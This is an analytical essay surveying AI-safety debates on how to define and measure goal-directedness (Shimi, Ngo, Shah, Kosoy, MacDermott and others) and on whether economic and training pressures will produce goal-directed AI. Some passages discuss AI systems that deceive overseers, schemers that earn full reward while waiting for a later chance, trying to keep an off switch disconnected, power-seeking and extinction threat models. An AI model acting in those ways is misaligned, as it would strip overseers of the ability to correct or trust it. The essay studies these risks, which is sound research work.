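If two scores differ by d, the path is e^d times as probable under the better explanation. Circling is therefore hundreds of millions of times more probable for a device, and the straight path is about 900 times more probable for an agent. The method also classifies the slow route to the blue balloon as an agent's, so a system can count as an agent without being good at reaching its goal. The random moves fit both explanations badly, but the method gives them a 92% probability of coming from a device because it has no third option.

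These verdicts depend on which agents and devices the observer included in the comparison. One path seemed to head for one balloon and then turn towards another. It scored 64.49 as a device's and 92.14 as an agent's, until the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, which cut the agent score to 30.30. The path that turned at walls could not count as an agent's unless it led to a balloon, because every agent in the comparison had a balloon as its goal. Yet Shah told Shimi that a program that escapes from mazes by always following the right-hand wall seemed at least somewhat goal-directed to him, although he found it hard to see any model of the maze in it. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdicts depend on the observer. They call the probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Fernandez's search for the shortest program that predicts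 a system is a similar method, but it uses program length in place of the observer's expectations.

In 2020 Shimi stated a strict form of the behavioural view. He argued that people want to know how goal-directed a system is in order to predict whether it will be safe and whether it can compete with other systems. Since both depend only on what the system does, he concluded that goal-directedness should too. On this view, two systems that would act alike in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table and the other has a little person inside. The source code can help someone find out how goal-directed a system is, but it isn't part of the definition. Shah's two tic-tac-toe players still differ on this view, because they play differently once the rules are reversed.

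A commenter replied that the conclusion doesn't follow, because goal-directedness might be a cause of behaviour, and a cause can help predict an effect without being defined by it. For example, a doctor may care about an infection only because of the fever it will cause, but still define the infection by the bacterium. Shimi conceded that the argument probably failed but kept the conclusion.

### Looking for the search

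In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. They coined the term "mesa-optimisation" for cases where training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. A delivery robot would be a learned optimiser if it considered several routes, estimated how long each would take and chose the quickest, but a robot that had simply learned to turn left at the church would not be one, even if it always arrived at the same time as the first robot.

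This definition doesn't mention an observer, unlike the probabilities in *Agents and Devices*. It also distinguishes the training algorithm's search for a network that scores well from a search that the network may then run with a different objective.

Ngo called the definition a promising start. Besides his doubts about the phrase "explicitly represented", he objected that the definition doesn't separate planners such as people from "local" optimisers such as gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training networks. Gradient descent is a kind of search, and a programmer specifies its objective explicitly. But it doesn't compare possible futures, and nobody expects it to resist when an engineer stops the training run.

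He still thought one had to look inside a system, because real systems are not perfectly rational. Suppose a woman walks to a railway station that has closed for the day. She may want a train and not know about the closure, or know about it and want the walk. Or she may have known, meant to go to the bus stop, and taken her usual turn out of habit. If she never made mistakes and an observer knew her beliefs, her route would tell the observer a lot about her goal. Without those assumptions, the observer can explain the same walk by a different motive or a different mistake.

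Orseau and colleagues had a partial answer, which was to model an agent's mistakes as random slips. This works for a triangle that wanders on its way to a balloon, but less well for a chess player who never looks more than two moves ahead. The player's mistakes all come from that one limitation, so an observer who treats them as random will be wrong about which traps the player will fall into. The observer could add short-sighted players to the list of possible agents, but would have to think of them first, and examining how the player chooses moves is a good way to get the idea.

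### Where Shimi and Ngo came closer

Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps to predict how dangerous they are, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, since one may be tired and go to bed. Anger is also hard to define purely by behaviour, because some angry people only fantasise about punching someone, and people who aren't angry can pretend to be.

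Shimi answered that if he only wanted to know whether Ngo would punch him, real and pretended anger would be the same thing as long as they led to the same actions in every situation at every time. He admitted that nobody could know someone's actions that completely.

Ngo thought the argument failed here. He didn't see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike without thinking in basically the same way, except by using an infinite lookup table. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket engineer that her concept of length is no good because an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light. He also gave the example of AlphaGo, which examines many possible continuations before moving, though one of its networks plays very good Go without doing so. The full program's games and the network's would look much alike to a spectator,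 but knowing which one is playing helps predict how it will handle an unfamiliar position.

Shimi could accept the example, since a difference on unfamiliar positions is a difference in behaviour. He made a similar reply to Mark Xu, whose *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) defines both kinds of goal-directedness. For Xu, a system is behaviourally goal-directed if supposing that it has a goal helps to predict its actions, and mechanistically goal-directed if supposing this helps to predict its internal structure. Similarly, a person can be called honest for usually telling the truth or for valuing it. Xu mentioned two maze-solvers that behave the same, although one relies on good rules of thumb and the other on systematic search. Shimi objected that they match only in the mazes people have used to train or test them, and that they would behave differently in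 some other maze.

By 2021 the practical disagreement was small. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi denied being a behaviourist and wrote that checking for goal-directedness probably requires knowledge of a system's structure, since there may be no other feasible way to predict what it will do. He said the main way he could be wrong was if nobody could precisely describe the range of behaviour that goal-directed systems show. A commenter asked about a system that temporarily behaves like something else to deceive people. Shimi replied that it would eventually have to pursue its goal to achieve it. This reply defends the definition, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand whether to deploy the system.

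The remaining disagreement was mostly about the order of work. Shimi wanted to define goal-directedness first and then explain how training produces it. Ngo wanted to study how training gives rise to the relevant kinds of thinking. He pointed out that there were no AGIs to observe yet, and that the observed behaviour of a deceptive one would be a poor guide. If a system turned out to be dangerous, its developers would also need to know which part of the training to change. But he thought both approaches were incomplete, and expected researchers to go back and forth between definitions and examples.

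Xu suspected that the two definitions would usually apply to the same systems. He conjectured that an agent that reliably achieves complicated goals in varied environments will contain an explicit search and an explicit goal. If so, people could infer much about how a system works inside from the range of things it can do. But the conjecture depends on how much a large enough collection of rules of thumb could achieve, which Xu left open.

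### Five tests for a definition

In a January 2021 literature review, Shimi, Campolo and Collman collected what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness. They found five recurring themes and turned each into a test for any proposed definition.

| Theme | What the test requires |
|---|---|
| What goals are | Goals are a narrower class than all utility functions, or something else, such as concepts |
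| Explainability | The more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal-based explanation outperforms a mechanical one |
| Generalisation | More goal-directed systems adapt better when their surroundings change |
| Far-sightedness | More goal-directed systems have goals that extend over longer periods |
| Competence | A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but efficiency rises with goal-directedness |

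The test about goals rules out the utility function Shah constructed for his twitching robot. Far-sightedness differs from the other tests because it comes almost entirely from AI safety. A psychologist would call a rat goal-directed if it presses a lever for a pellet due in two seconds, but worries about deception and gathering resources concern systems that look further ahead.

Xu left far-sightedness out of his mechanistic version because the difference between a short-sighted planner and a long-sighted one can be a single number. Many planning programs multiply the value of a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. If two otherwise identical programs set γ to 0.9 and 0.999, a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its value in the first and about 90% in the second. This is a good reason to separate having a goal from having a dangerous one. Shimi replied, however,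 that he thought of far-sightedness as part of a system's internal structure more than its behaviour.

The competence test has two parts because a novice at chess wants to win as much as a grandmaster does. Dennett would say that the novice has worse beliefs about the game. But if a player is so hopeless that no move seems to have a purpose, an observer has no evidence of a goal. The reviewers mentioned the quantiliser, a design proposed by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, as a possible counterexample on efficiency. It picks at random among the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the best. Given 1,000 equally likely plans for making paperclips, a quantiliser that samples from the top tenth has only a 1% chance of choosing the most extreme. It would probably still make plenty of paperclips, so its lower efficiency may be little evidence that it lacks a goal.

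They then applied the tests to four proposals. The intentional stance did well on explainability and generalisation, but Dennett had left both "goal" and "better explained" vague. Ngo's six criteria also did fairly well, although the concepts he thinks goals consist of are hard to examine, and his was the only work they had read that made self-awareness a condition of goal-directedness.

Kosoy's proposal was the only fully mathematical one. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of something, and let a goal consist of a utility function and some starting beliefs. A policy then has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a goal for which, roughly,

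K(any policy that does at least as well) ≥ K(the goal) + g

A high g means that no one can match the policy's results with a rule much shorter than g bits plus the length of the goal's description. If two policies have the same goal, the one with more goal-directed intelligence does better at it, as the efficiency test requires. The reviewers considered Kosoy's definition and the utility-function version of the intentional stance the most promising, but said that Kosoy's was so compressed that it needed more study.

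A commenter objected to the whole method of collecting opinions and proposed looking instead for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and concluding that the arguments are wrong if there isn't one. Shah also said he would choose a definition that way. He remarked that the section on explainability captured what people mean by goals but might not reveal much about risk. Shimi thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no suitable definition exists, and bet that whether the arguments hold would depend on the ideas people already associate with goals. The objection has merit, because a definition could pass all five tests without separating dangerous systems from safe ones.

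### A score for the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a quantitative measure. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its decisions can be predicted from the hypothesis that it is optimising that function. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

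For every level of success a mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, they construct the most random behaviour that reaches that level. They then choose the one that best predicts the real mouse, and subtract the score for guessing at random:

goal-directedness = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)

The best model here also goes for the cheese 80% of the time, so the result is

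(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score for running away can be made negative if preferred.

Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. A system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. If the utility function is unknown, one can try a class of candidates and keep the highest score. Longer tasks allow higher total scores because each decision can provide more evidence of a goal.

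Another result is that if a system can influence next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long term, but they may not be able to distinguish a long-term goal from a short-term one.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target region on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. Enlarging the target from one square to four lowered the agent's score for the intended goal, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of goal-directedness. The score over a class of possible goals stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, which made it look as if its goal was to reach only those.

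MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends heavily on what the researcher chooses to measure. If the possible goals include a system's own actions, any policy that never acts at random can get the maximum score, even one that only makes a robot twitch. They avoid this by measuring goals about something else, such as the state of the grid. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of an environment. They conclude that the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, that a low score doesn't rule it out, and that methods that look inside a network might one day do better.

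### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject both behavioural and mechanistic measures of goal-directedness, arguing that none can be objective. They first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. A mouse that is searching may then behave exactly like one that is strolling about. If the grid contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, nobody can tell whether the mouse was trying to reach it.

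They admit that problems of this kind are technical and fairly easy to fix. It isn't clear that much needs fixing, since a score of zero is reasonable when nothing the mouse does could count as evidence, and a researcher can get evidence by putting the cheese back.

The point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or to stop another mouse from having it. Experiments can test each possibility, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but one can always think of another possible goal, so no finite set of experiments will identify a single, fully specified one. This is also a practical problem, since the agent in the windy grid seemed to have a narrower goal than the one the researchers had given it.

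With two mice, the mathematics also becomes much harder. If one walks away from the cheese, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the bluff depends on what the first mouse expects the second to conclude. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That limits what anyone can compute, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure or that the answer is subjective.

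Rajcic and Søgaard argue against mechanistic measures because very different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal, and because part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify the task from a network's raw weights, but it did no better than chance.

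The mouse looking for something yellow is the stronger of these two objections. It resembles Tallinn's agents that learned to leave mazes, because the mouse's internals don't determine what it is looking for until somebody puts down a yellow sponge. The experiment is a much weaker objection, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense that anyone worries about, and the researchers acknowledge that the kind of program they used might have caused the failure. Raw weights are also an unpromising place to look for a goal. Most attempts to read a network's internal states examine its activations, the numbers it computes while working on a particular input.

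Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that calling anything an agent requires several arbitrary choices, including where to draw the boundary between it and its surroundings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

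Both sides may be making too much of the word "objective". Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, but people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed. Likewise, once researchers have fixed the utility function, the possible actions and the environment, they will all calculate the mouse's score as 0.19. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas nobody has a rule for converting a score about cheese into a score about food. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that "how goal-directed is this system?" has no single answer. But a safety team can ask a narrower question, such as how well the hypothesis that a system is trying to keep its off switch disconnected predicts its behaviour on a particular set of tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard allow for this kind of use and say they don't consider the measures fundamentally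 misguided.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to put AI agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watch what patterns of behaviour emerge, without attributing goals to the agents. This would cover the case of two mice better than a formula does. But researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence, for example, and a system that could recognise the simulation might behave differently outside it. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the way people use AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation may soon be out of date.

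Later work has tried to combine the two approaches. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared an agent's moves across a grid with the best possible moves, and decoded from its activations a rough map of where it seemed to place itself and its target. The moves were broadly consistent with the map. This begins to answer Ngo's worry about imperfect rationality, because an agent that heads the wrong way may be following a sensible plan based on a faulty map, and an observer who saw only its moves could wrongly conclude that it had no goal. What the researchers found in the activations still depended partly on their decision in advance to look for positions and targets.

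## Pressure from buyers, builders and training

In January 2019, a month after he disputed the coherence argument, Shah went through the reasons to expect that people would give intelligent systems goals, even if intelligence alone does not. He thought they probably would, because of what they want from machines and how they train them. If goals come from customers and training methods, developers can look for ways to meet the same demand without goal-directed systems, rather than only choosing which goals the systems have.

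AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives three reasons to expect superhuman systems to be goal-directed: such behaviour is likely to be valuable, training may produce it when nobody intends it, and coherence may strengthen it in systems that already have some. The first two reasons require evidence about buyers, developers and training, but not a theorem.

### From possible minds to likely ones

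In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the older arguments lacked a step of this kind. He complained that they reasoned from the range of possible minds to the minds people are likely to build. Most possible combinations of great intelligence and an ambitious goal might lead a machine to seek power, which would be alarming if developers picked a machine at random, but they don't.

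Garfinkel later explained that he accepted the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as usually stated, but objected to presentations that treated them as nearly enough to establish a high level of risk. A reader of Ngo's work thought Ngo had found the same gap, since Ngo also wanted a reason to expect people to build agents with large-scale goals. Ngo liked the connection, though he had been looking for a better definition of agency rather than starting from Garfinkel's objection.

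Counting possibilities can be a good way to reason when one knows nothing else. Someone in a related discussion gave the example of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. Nobody knows what its surface looks like, but one can be confident that it doesn't match a particular picture, because the picture covers only a tiny part of what is possible. The example works because nobody has any information about the planet or influence over it, whereas developers have a good deal of both when they train an AI.

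The same mistake can also make goals look necessary. A commenter told Shah that a randomly selected agent without goals would probably be useless or dangerous, just as most arrangements of wood don't make a working cart. Shah answered that nobody was going to choose an agent at random.

### Shah's reasons and doubts

People have goals and will want machines that help with them. Shah found this natural, but it only shows that a person and a machine *together* should pursue a goal. For example, a shopkeeper could decide each morning what an AI should do, and the AI could plan only until closing time. Shah didn't think this arrangement was safe, since very powerful planning over a single day could probably do serious harm, but it doesn't require the AI to have a long-term goal. But the shopkeeper has less to contribute as the AI improves. Once the AI is much more intelligent than the shopkeeper,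 the shopkeeper will probably do best to delegate most decisions to it, and the AI could then look mostly goal-directed anyway.

Pursuing an outcome can also lead to methods that nobody would have thought of. Shah's example was move 37, a surprising move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A program that only copied strong human players would have been very unlikely to play it. Shah considered this a good argument for goal-directed AI, because goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways to get better-than-human results. His only reply was that the dangers of goal-directed behaviour made it worth searching for alternatives.

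His next reason was reinforcement learning, which he thought the likeliest route to systems that exceed human performance. In its standard form, a system should choose actions that maximise

expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, as before, gives later rewards less weight. The sum has no last term, so a system that really maximised it would have a long-term goal.

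The systems of the time didn't behave like this. They repeated what had worked before and usually coped badly with situations outside their training. Researchers also trained them in episodes, such as single games, so Shah expected any goals they had to extend no further than the current episode. To train a system as a chief executive this way, developers would let it try many ways of running a company and score the results. If each attempt took five years, a thousand attempts would take 5,000 years. Shah expected developers to need some other method, which might not produce goals.

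Dai asked what stopped researchers from training systems to search for the best action. Shah replied that such methods already existed. The system learns to predict the effects of its actions, simulates many sequences and picks the one that looks best. But with plenty of data and computing power, it did worse than systems that simply learned which actions worked well. Shah suspected that its predictions were good only for situations it had already encountered. A search would then find either something familiar or a nonsense action that looked good only because the predictions were wrong.

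Humans, the one clear example of general intelligence, also seem quite goal-directed. Shah called this a sample of one, or perhaps a few counting intelligent animals such as octopuses, which have a very different evolutionary history. All of them came from evolution, which he called a relatively stupid blind search. He took them as a reason to be more wary of creating AI by evolutionary search, but as little evidence about other methods.

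The last reason was that a goal makes a system predictable. Shah could not say what moves Magnus Carlsen would make against him at chess, but he could say that Carlsen would win. He didn't understand why anyone would find this attractive in an AI, because if goal-directed systems tend to cause catastrophes, being able to predict the catastrophe is a poor reason to build one. He also expected developers to know enough about their own systems to make better predictions without assuming a goal. His objection is convincing on safety, but buyers may still value this predictability. Someone who hires an accountant, for example, wants to know that the tax return will be right and doesn't much care how the accountant does the calculations.

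Despite his doubts, Shah concluded that people would build goal-directed AI by default, because they can easily state what they want from AI as goals and because reinforcement learning researchers aim to build systems that pursue goals.

### What training selects for

Demand for goal-directed systems can produce them only if training can give a system goals. Ngo described agency as a set of abilities that a system has to develop in training and that will not arise "without selection for it". He could imagine language models improving until they answered questions no human could, without having any of the six traits he had listed. He compared them to the human visual system, which is very useful but isn't very goal-directed in its own right.

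Ngo supported this view with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills that seem most complex to people are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. A computer can easily multiply two ten-digit numbers, for example, but struggles to fold a shirt. A common explanation is that evolution worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult they are. Because goals and desires are also deeply ingrained, Ngo thought it might be easier to build an AI that does scientific research than one that wants things as people do. He suggested that understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us because evolution selected our ancestors for their ability to improve their situation.

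Moravec's paradox gives some reason to expect machines without human-like desires, but little reason to expect that planning will be hard for them. Hunger and fear evolved long ago, while drawing up a ten-year plan is a recent human skill that takes effort, which makes it more like arithmetic than walking. Chess programs compared long sequences of moves decades before robots could fold a shirt.

Ngo also set out the opposing case. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to achieve their goals in an open-ended environment. Developers might create AGI similarly, by training a system in a complex simulated world or through extended conversations. In such settings, systems that consider the distant effects of their actions will generally do better, so training will favour them. Competition should increase this pressure, because a system must change its plans when opponents interfere,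 and it benefits from considering more options and looking further ahead than they do. But Ngo found the overall effect of many interacting agents very hard to predict, since interaction among humans also produced altruism, including some that people practise regardless of consequences.

It is also uncertain whether short episodes keep a system's goals short-term. A commenter pointed out to Shah that a system might learn that something is good for reward without learning that it stops mattering when the episode ends. Shah replied that training would plausibly correct this, because a system that spent a whole episode making money for later would earn no reward in that episode, and training would select against it. But training doesn't select against a system that, like a schemer, earns full reward now and waits for a later opportunity.

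Ngo was very uncertain which training regimes would work best for AGI. If several worked, he expected economic pressure to push researchers towards those that produced the most agentic systems, because these would be the most useful. The broader the task, the more it helps if a system can work out methods it wasn't specifically trained to use. He compared a question-answering system that is merely good at answering accurately with one whose goal is to help its users understand the world. If a student asks for the compound interest formula, the first system supplies it, while the second might notice that the student has misunderstood percentages and explain those first.

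This prediction assumes that alignment problems don't become serious until AGI is close. If highly agentic systems caused expensive trouble earlier, buyers would have a reason to choose less agentic ones.

### Convergent rationality

Ngo mentioned one source of pressure that does not depend on customers. A system that can modify itself has an incentive to become more agentic, since this would help it achieve its goals, and people already try to do the same in limited ways. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, asked more generally whether systems tend to become more "rational", meaning more like agents that choose actions for their consequences, as they become more capable. In its strong form, the thesis is that unlimited growth in a system's capability drives unlimited growth in its agency. Omohundro had argued for something similar, but according to Krueger, that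 argument assumes an AI that is already rational enough.

A trained system may acquire an ability that its designers left out. The discussion of Krueger's post included a small example. OpenAI had trained simulated robots using a network with no internal memory, and the researchers believed that in some cases a robot stored information in the position of its arms, which it could read later.

Krueger wanted to separate his thesis from the claim that people will deliberately build goal-directed agents, though he considered human incentives the larger and more important source of risk. Shah couldn't see what was left of the thesis without human purposes. He thought a network might become a learned optimiser, but only because that was the simplest way to do the tasks people had set. The robots fit Shah's description, since remembering things presumably helped them get reward, so they don't show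 that capability produces agency regardless of the task.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, thought people should not dismiss the thesis on such grounds. He argued that even a 1% chance of its being true might matter for strategy, so anyone who relies on it being false needs quite strong evidence. He added that a very advanced image classifier might never become an agent, but somebody would eventually use the same technology for reinforcement learning or ask a model to imitate an agent. His second point is persuasive even for someone who rejects convergent rationality, because one developer who wants an agent is enough for this to happen.

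### The argument in steps

In a comment on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Dai had argued that competition could lead people to build goal-directed machines. Some people pursue goals at least some of the time, and people can probably build machines that are better than they are at achieving goals. Some will be very tempted to do so, and the most obvious way for others to compete or defend themselves is to build their own. Dai concluded that if nobody has learned to specify the right goals by then, or found another way to stop the machines, the universe will end up directed towards the wrong goals. Shah agreed with this argument but said it left room for solutions other than learning to align a goal-directed AI.

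Dai's steps, combined with Ngo's claims about training and demand, give the following argument:

1. People will pay for AI that advances their goals.
2. On many valuable tasks, a system that works out its own methods will do better than one that depends on instructions.
3. Training can produce the abilities such a system needs.
4. Once some people have these systems, their rivals will need them too.
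5. The danger will not deter builders.
6. Therefore, people will build powerful goal-directed systems.

Joseph Carlsmith later made a similar claim about incentives as part of an argument with six premises. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* divides them into two about whether advanced AI will be agentic and strategically aware, and four about whether it will disempower humanity. The six steps above address only the first question.

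Few people dispute that buyers want help with their goals. Dai thought some buyers might have further reasons to want an AI with goals of its own. Groups that don't trust each other could jointly build an agent and verify that its goals combined their interests. People worried about manipulation, or about their values drifting, might want an agent whose goals didn't change. But Dai said they would have to build such agents only if they found no other way that worked as well.

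Military systems offer good evidence that human involvement can be a disadvantage. A commenter on Shah's reasons described the US military's plans to move its robot weapons from operators "in the loop", who order each attack, to operators "on the loop", who supervise and can intervene. With some missile defence systems, operators already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. An underwater drone can't stay in constant contact with its operator if it has to remain hidden. These examples show a demand for speed and independence, which doesn't always require much goal-directedness. A missile defence system, for example, can react in a second without long-term planning.

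Shah didn't think competition would force people to give up directing AI systems altogether. An owner could give an AI a new instruction every minute, one instruction for all time, or something in between, depending on how competitive the AI needed to be. Researchers could also make human feedback more efficient, and governments could reduce competition by law. This reply is fair, but it suggests that owners under pressure will let their AI run longer and longer between instructions.

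Training can reward the necessary abilities when a task is short enough to practise many times. A five-year job is too long for that, so developers must either hope that abilities learned on shorter tasks carry over or find another method. The argument is therefore stronger for systems that can finish a week's work than for systems that would run a company.

It is less clear whether rivals must respond with goal-directed agents of their own. One commenter suggested to Dai that agents that were not primarily goal-directed could defend people well, especially if they were built first, and might be easier to align. Dai disagreed at least in part, arguing that humans are not generally safe either, and that an AI serving them could change their surroundings so quickly that their judgement stopped being reliable. Kosoy made the stronger objection that protection against hostile AI would require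 sophisticated long-term plans in the physical world, and that the ability to make such plans is goal-directed almost by definition.

Kosoy may be right about the most demanding kinds of defence. But a rival generally needs equal results and may not need the same kind of machine to get them. For example, a navy that faces enemy submarines can counter them with aircraft. How far this applies to AI depends on whether designs that are not goal-directed can perform as well as those that are.

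### Who pays for a catastrophe

In his August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah suggested that the danger would restrain builders, since they stand to lose as much as anyone if humanity dies out. He rejected a comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side relies on being able to hurt the other, because an AI that destroyed humanity would destroy its makers too. Even if the United States and China believed that whoever reached AGI first would win the universe, he expected them to take much less risk, because extinction would be worse than losing.

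On this reasoning, a risk of catastrophe lowers what a goal-directed system is worth. An invented example shows how much this depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a company can sell a goal-directed product worth 100 or a safe product worth 80. The goal-directed product has a 1% chance of causing harm of 5,000, so its expected harm is 50. If s is the share of the harm that the company bears, then

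value of the goal-directed product to the company = 100 − (s × 50)

| Share of the harm the company bears | Goal-directed product | Safe product | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 80 | Safe |
| 40% | 80 | 80 | Equal |
| 10% | 95 | 80 | Goal-directed |
| 0% | 100 | 80 | Goal-directed |

For society as a whole, the comparison is always 50 against 80. Shah's reply holds for a company that bears more than 40% of the harm. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so it will bear only a small part of any harm much larger than its value. Laws that made it insure against the harm would raise its share and might make the safe product the better choice for the company.

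The company's directors might still accept a risk of extinction, even though they would die too and so seem unable to leave the harm to others. If they consider only their own lives, families and property, and value these at 1,000 in the same units, their expected loss is 10. The goal-directed product is then worth 90 to them, and they will sell it. To reach Shah's conclusion, they must care enough about everyone else, or fear their own deaths enough, to put the loss above 2,000.

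They must also estimate the risk correctly. If they think the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% instead of 1%, the product seems worth 90 even if they count all the harm. When several companies make separate estimates, the most optimistic one is likely to go first. Losses don't necessarily deter the others. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, and financial companies kept trusting algorithms with enormous sums.

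Competition can change which product is the better choice for a company, even when the companies estimate the risk correctly and bear all the harm. Suppose two companies compete, and the safe product is worth only 20 to its maker if the rival sells the goal-directed one. Each goal-directed product carries an independent 1% risk of a catastrophe in which each company would lose 5,000. If both sell one, the chance of catastrophe is 1.99% and the expected harm to each company is 99.5. The table gives the result for the first company.

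| First company sells | Rival sells the safe product | Rival sells the goal-directed product |
|---|---|---|
| Safe product | 80 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Goal-directed product | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 99.5 = 0.5 |

If each company trusts the other to sell the safe product, both will do so and get 80. If each expects the other to sell the goal-directed one, both will sell it and get 0.5. This partly supports Shah, since neither company gains by being the only one to sell the goal-directed product, but each may still take the risk if it expects the other to. Shah's answer was that AI would probably improve gradually, so coming second would shift the balance of power a little and there would be no clear moment of victory. In the example, the safe product would then keep most of its value. If it were still worth 60 beside a goal-directed rival, the company that sold it would get 10, which is better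 than 0.5.

### Shah's change of view

By June 2019, when he commented on Krueger's post, Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed AI, because they had some idea how to do it and didn't know how to build a superintelligent AI that had no goals but could still be combined with a person to pursue that person's goals. Two months later he guessed there was a 30% to 40% chance that people would create AGI within two decades using roughly existing techniques and, if they did, about a 70% chance that it would be a learned optimiser.

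He reasoned that the standard training algorithm is slow and simple, so for many tasks the best solution it can find is a network that does its own search. A program learning tic-tac-toe, for example, might start with rules such as taking the centre square and eventually arrive at minimax. Shah still expected the optimiser inside an AGI to be a mixture of rules of thumb that nobody could divide neatly into an objective and an intelligence. He thought such an optimiser was less likely to pursue power and survival as single-mindedly as in the older arguments.

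He later admitted to Kosoy that large-scale reinforcement learning looked more likely to lead to general intelligence than he had thought, which weakened one of his main doubts from January 2019. He had also once thought that an assistant that adopts whatever goal its owner has was not goal-directed, because it would drop a goal as soon as its owner did. In a later comment he said he would no longer call such an assistant "not goal-directed", though he still thought it differed in an important way from a system with a goal of its own.

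When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He considered catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but saw no compelling argument that it would happen by default. One reason was that developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to seek short-term reward rather than the ambitious long-term goals that lead to power-seeking. He had come to expect goal-directed systems, but not ones with very long-term goals. However, the one-week limit held only "for now", and a customer who wants an AI to manage a five-year project has a reason to pay developers to extend it.

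## The case for useful systems without goals of their own

Shah expected people to build goal-directed AI by default. In January 2019 he nevertheless urged researchers to look for other designs that would give people what they want, because aligning a system that explicitly maximises a reward seemed so hard.

Shah thought developers might build systems whose good behaviour comes from the way they reason, instead of from a utility function they are given. One of his examples was an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It wouldn't stop its owner from giving it a new job, even if that prevented it from finishing the old one, because it would infer that its owner doesn't want to be stopped. Developers couldn't get its utility function slightly wrong, because it wouldn't have one. Shah thought nobody knew enough to rule out such a system,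 though he didn't claim to know how to build it.

### Five designs and a bicycle factory

Suppose the owner of a small bicycle factory wants an AI to run it for a year. A goal-directed system could take a goal such as higher profit and work out how to achieve it. Researchers have proposed several designs that would do only part of this.

An imitator learns from records of what capable managers did, and then does what it predicts such a manager would do next. It has all six of Ngo's abilities, each at about a person's level.

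Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent could also do things that no manager has thought of. Christiano imagined an overseer called Hugh, and an agent that estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. When choosing an action a, the agent maximises something different from a goal-directed one:

goal-directed agent: expected value of the outcome of a

approval-directed agent: expected rating that Hugh would give a

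This lowers the agent's consequentialism and scale, because the agent doesn't have to consider outcomes beyond the rating. Hugh may approve of ordering extra steel in March because he expects a busy summer, but the agent doesn't have to make that prediction itself.

As Shah described them, Drexler's services divide the work among many systems, each with a limited task that ends after a set time. One service might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the first step and then leave instructions for the next. A service can still pursue a goal during its hour, so the design reduces scale more than it reduces consequentialism. It also makes the collection less coherent if no service is responsible for the entire plan. Shah did not want the services to maximise their combined reward over all time, since that would bring back the danger of getting a goal slightly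 wrong.

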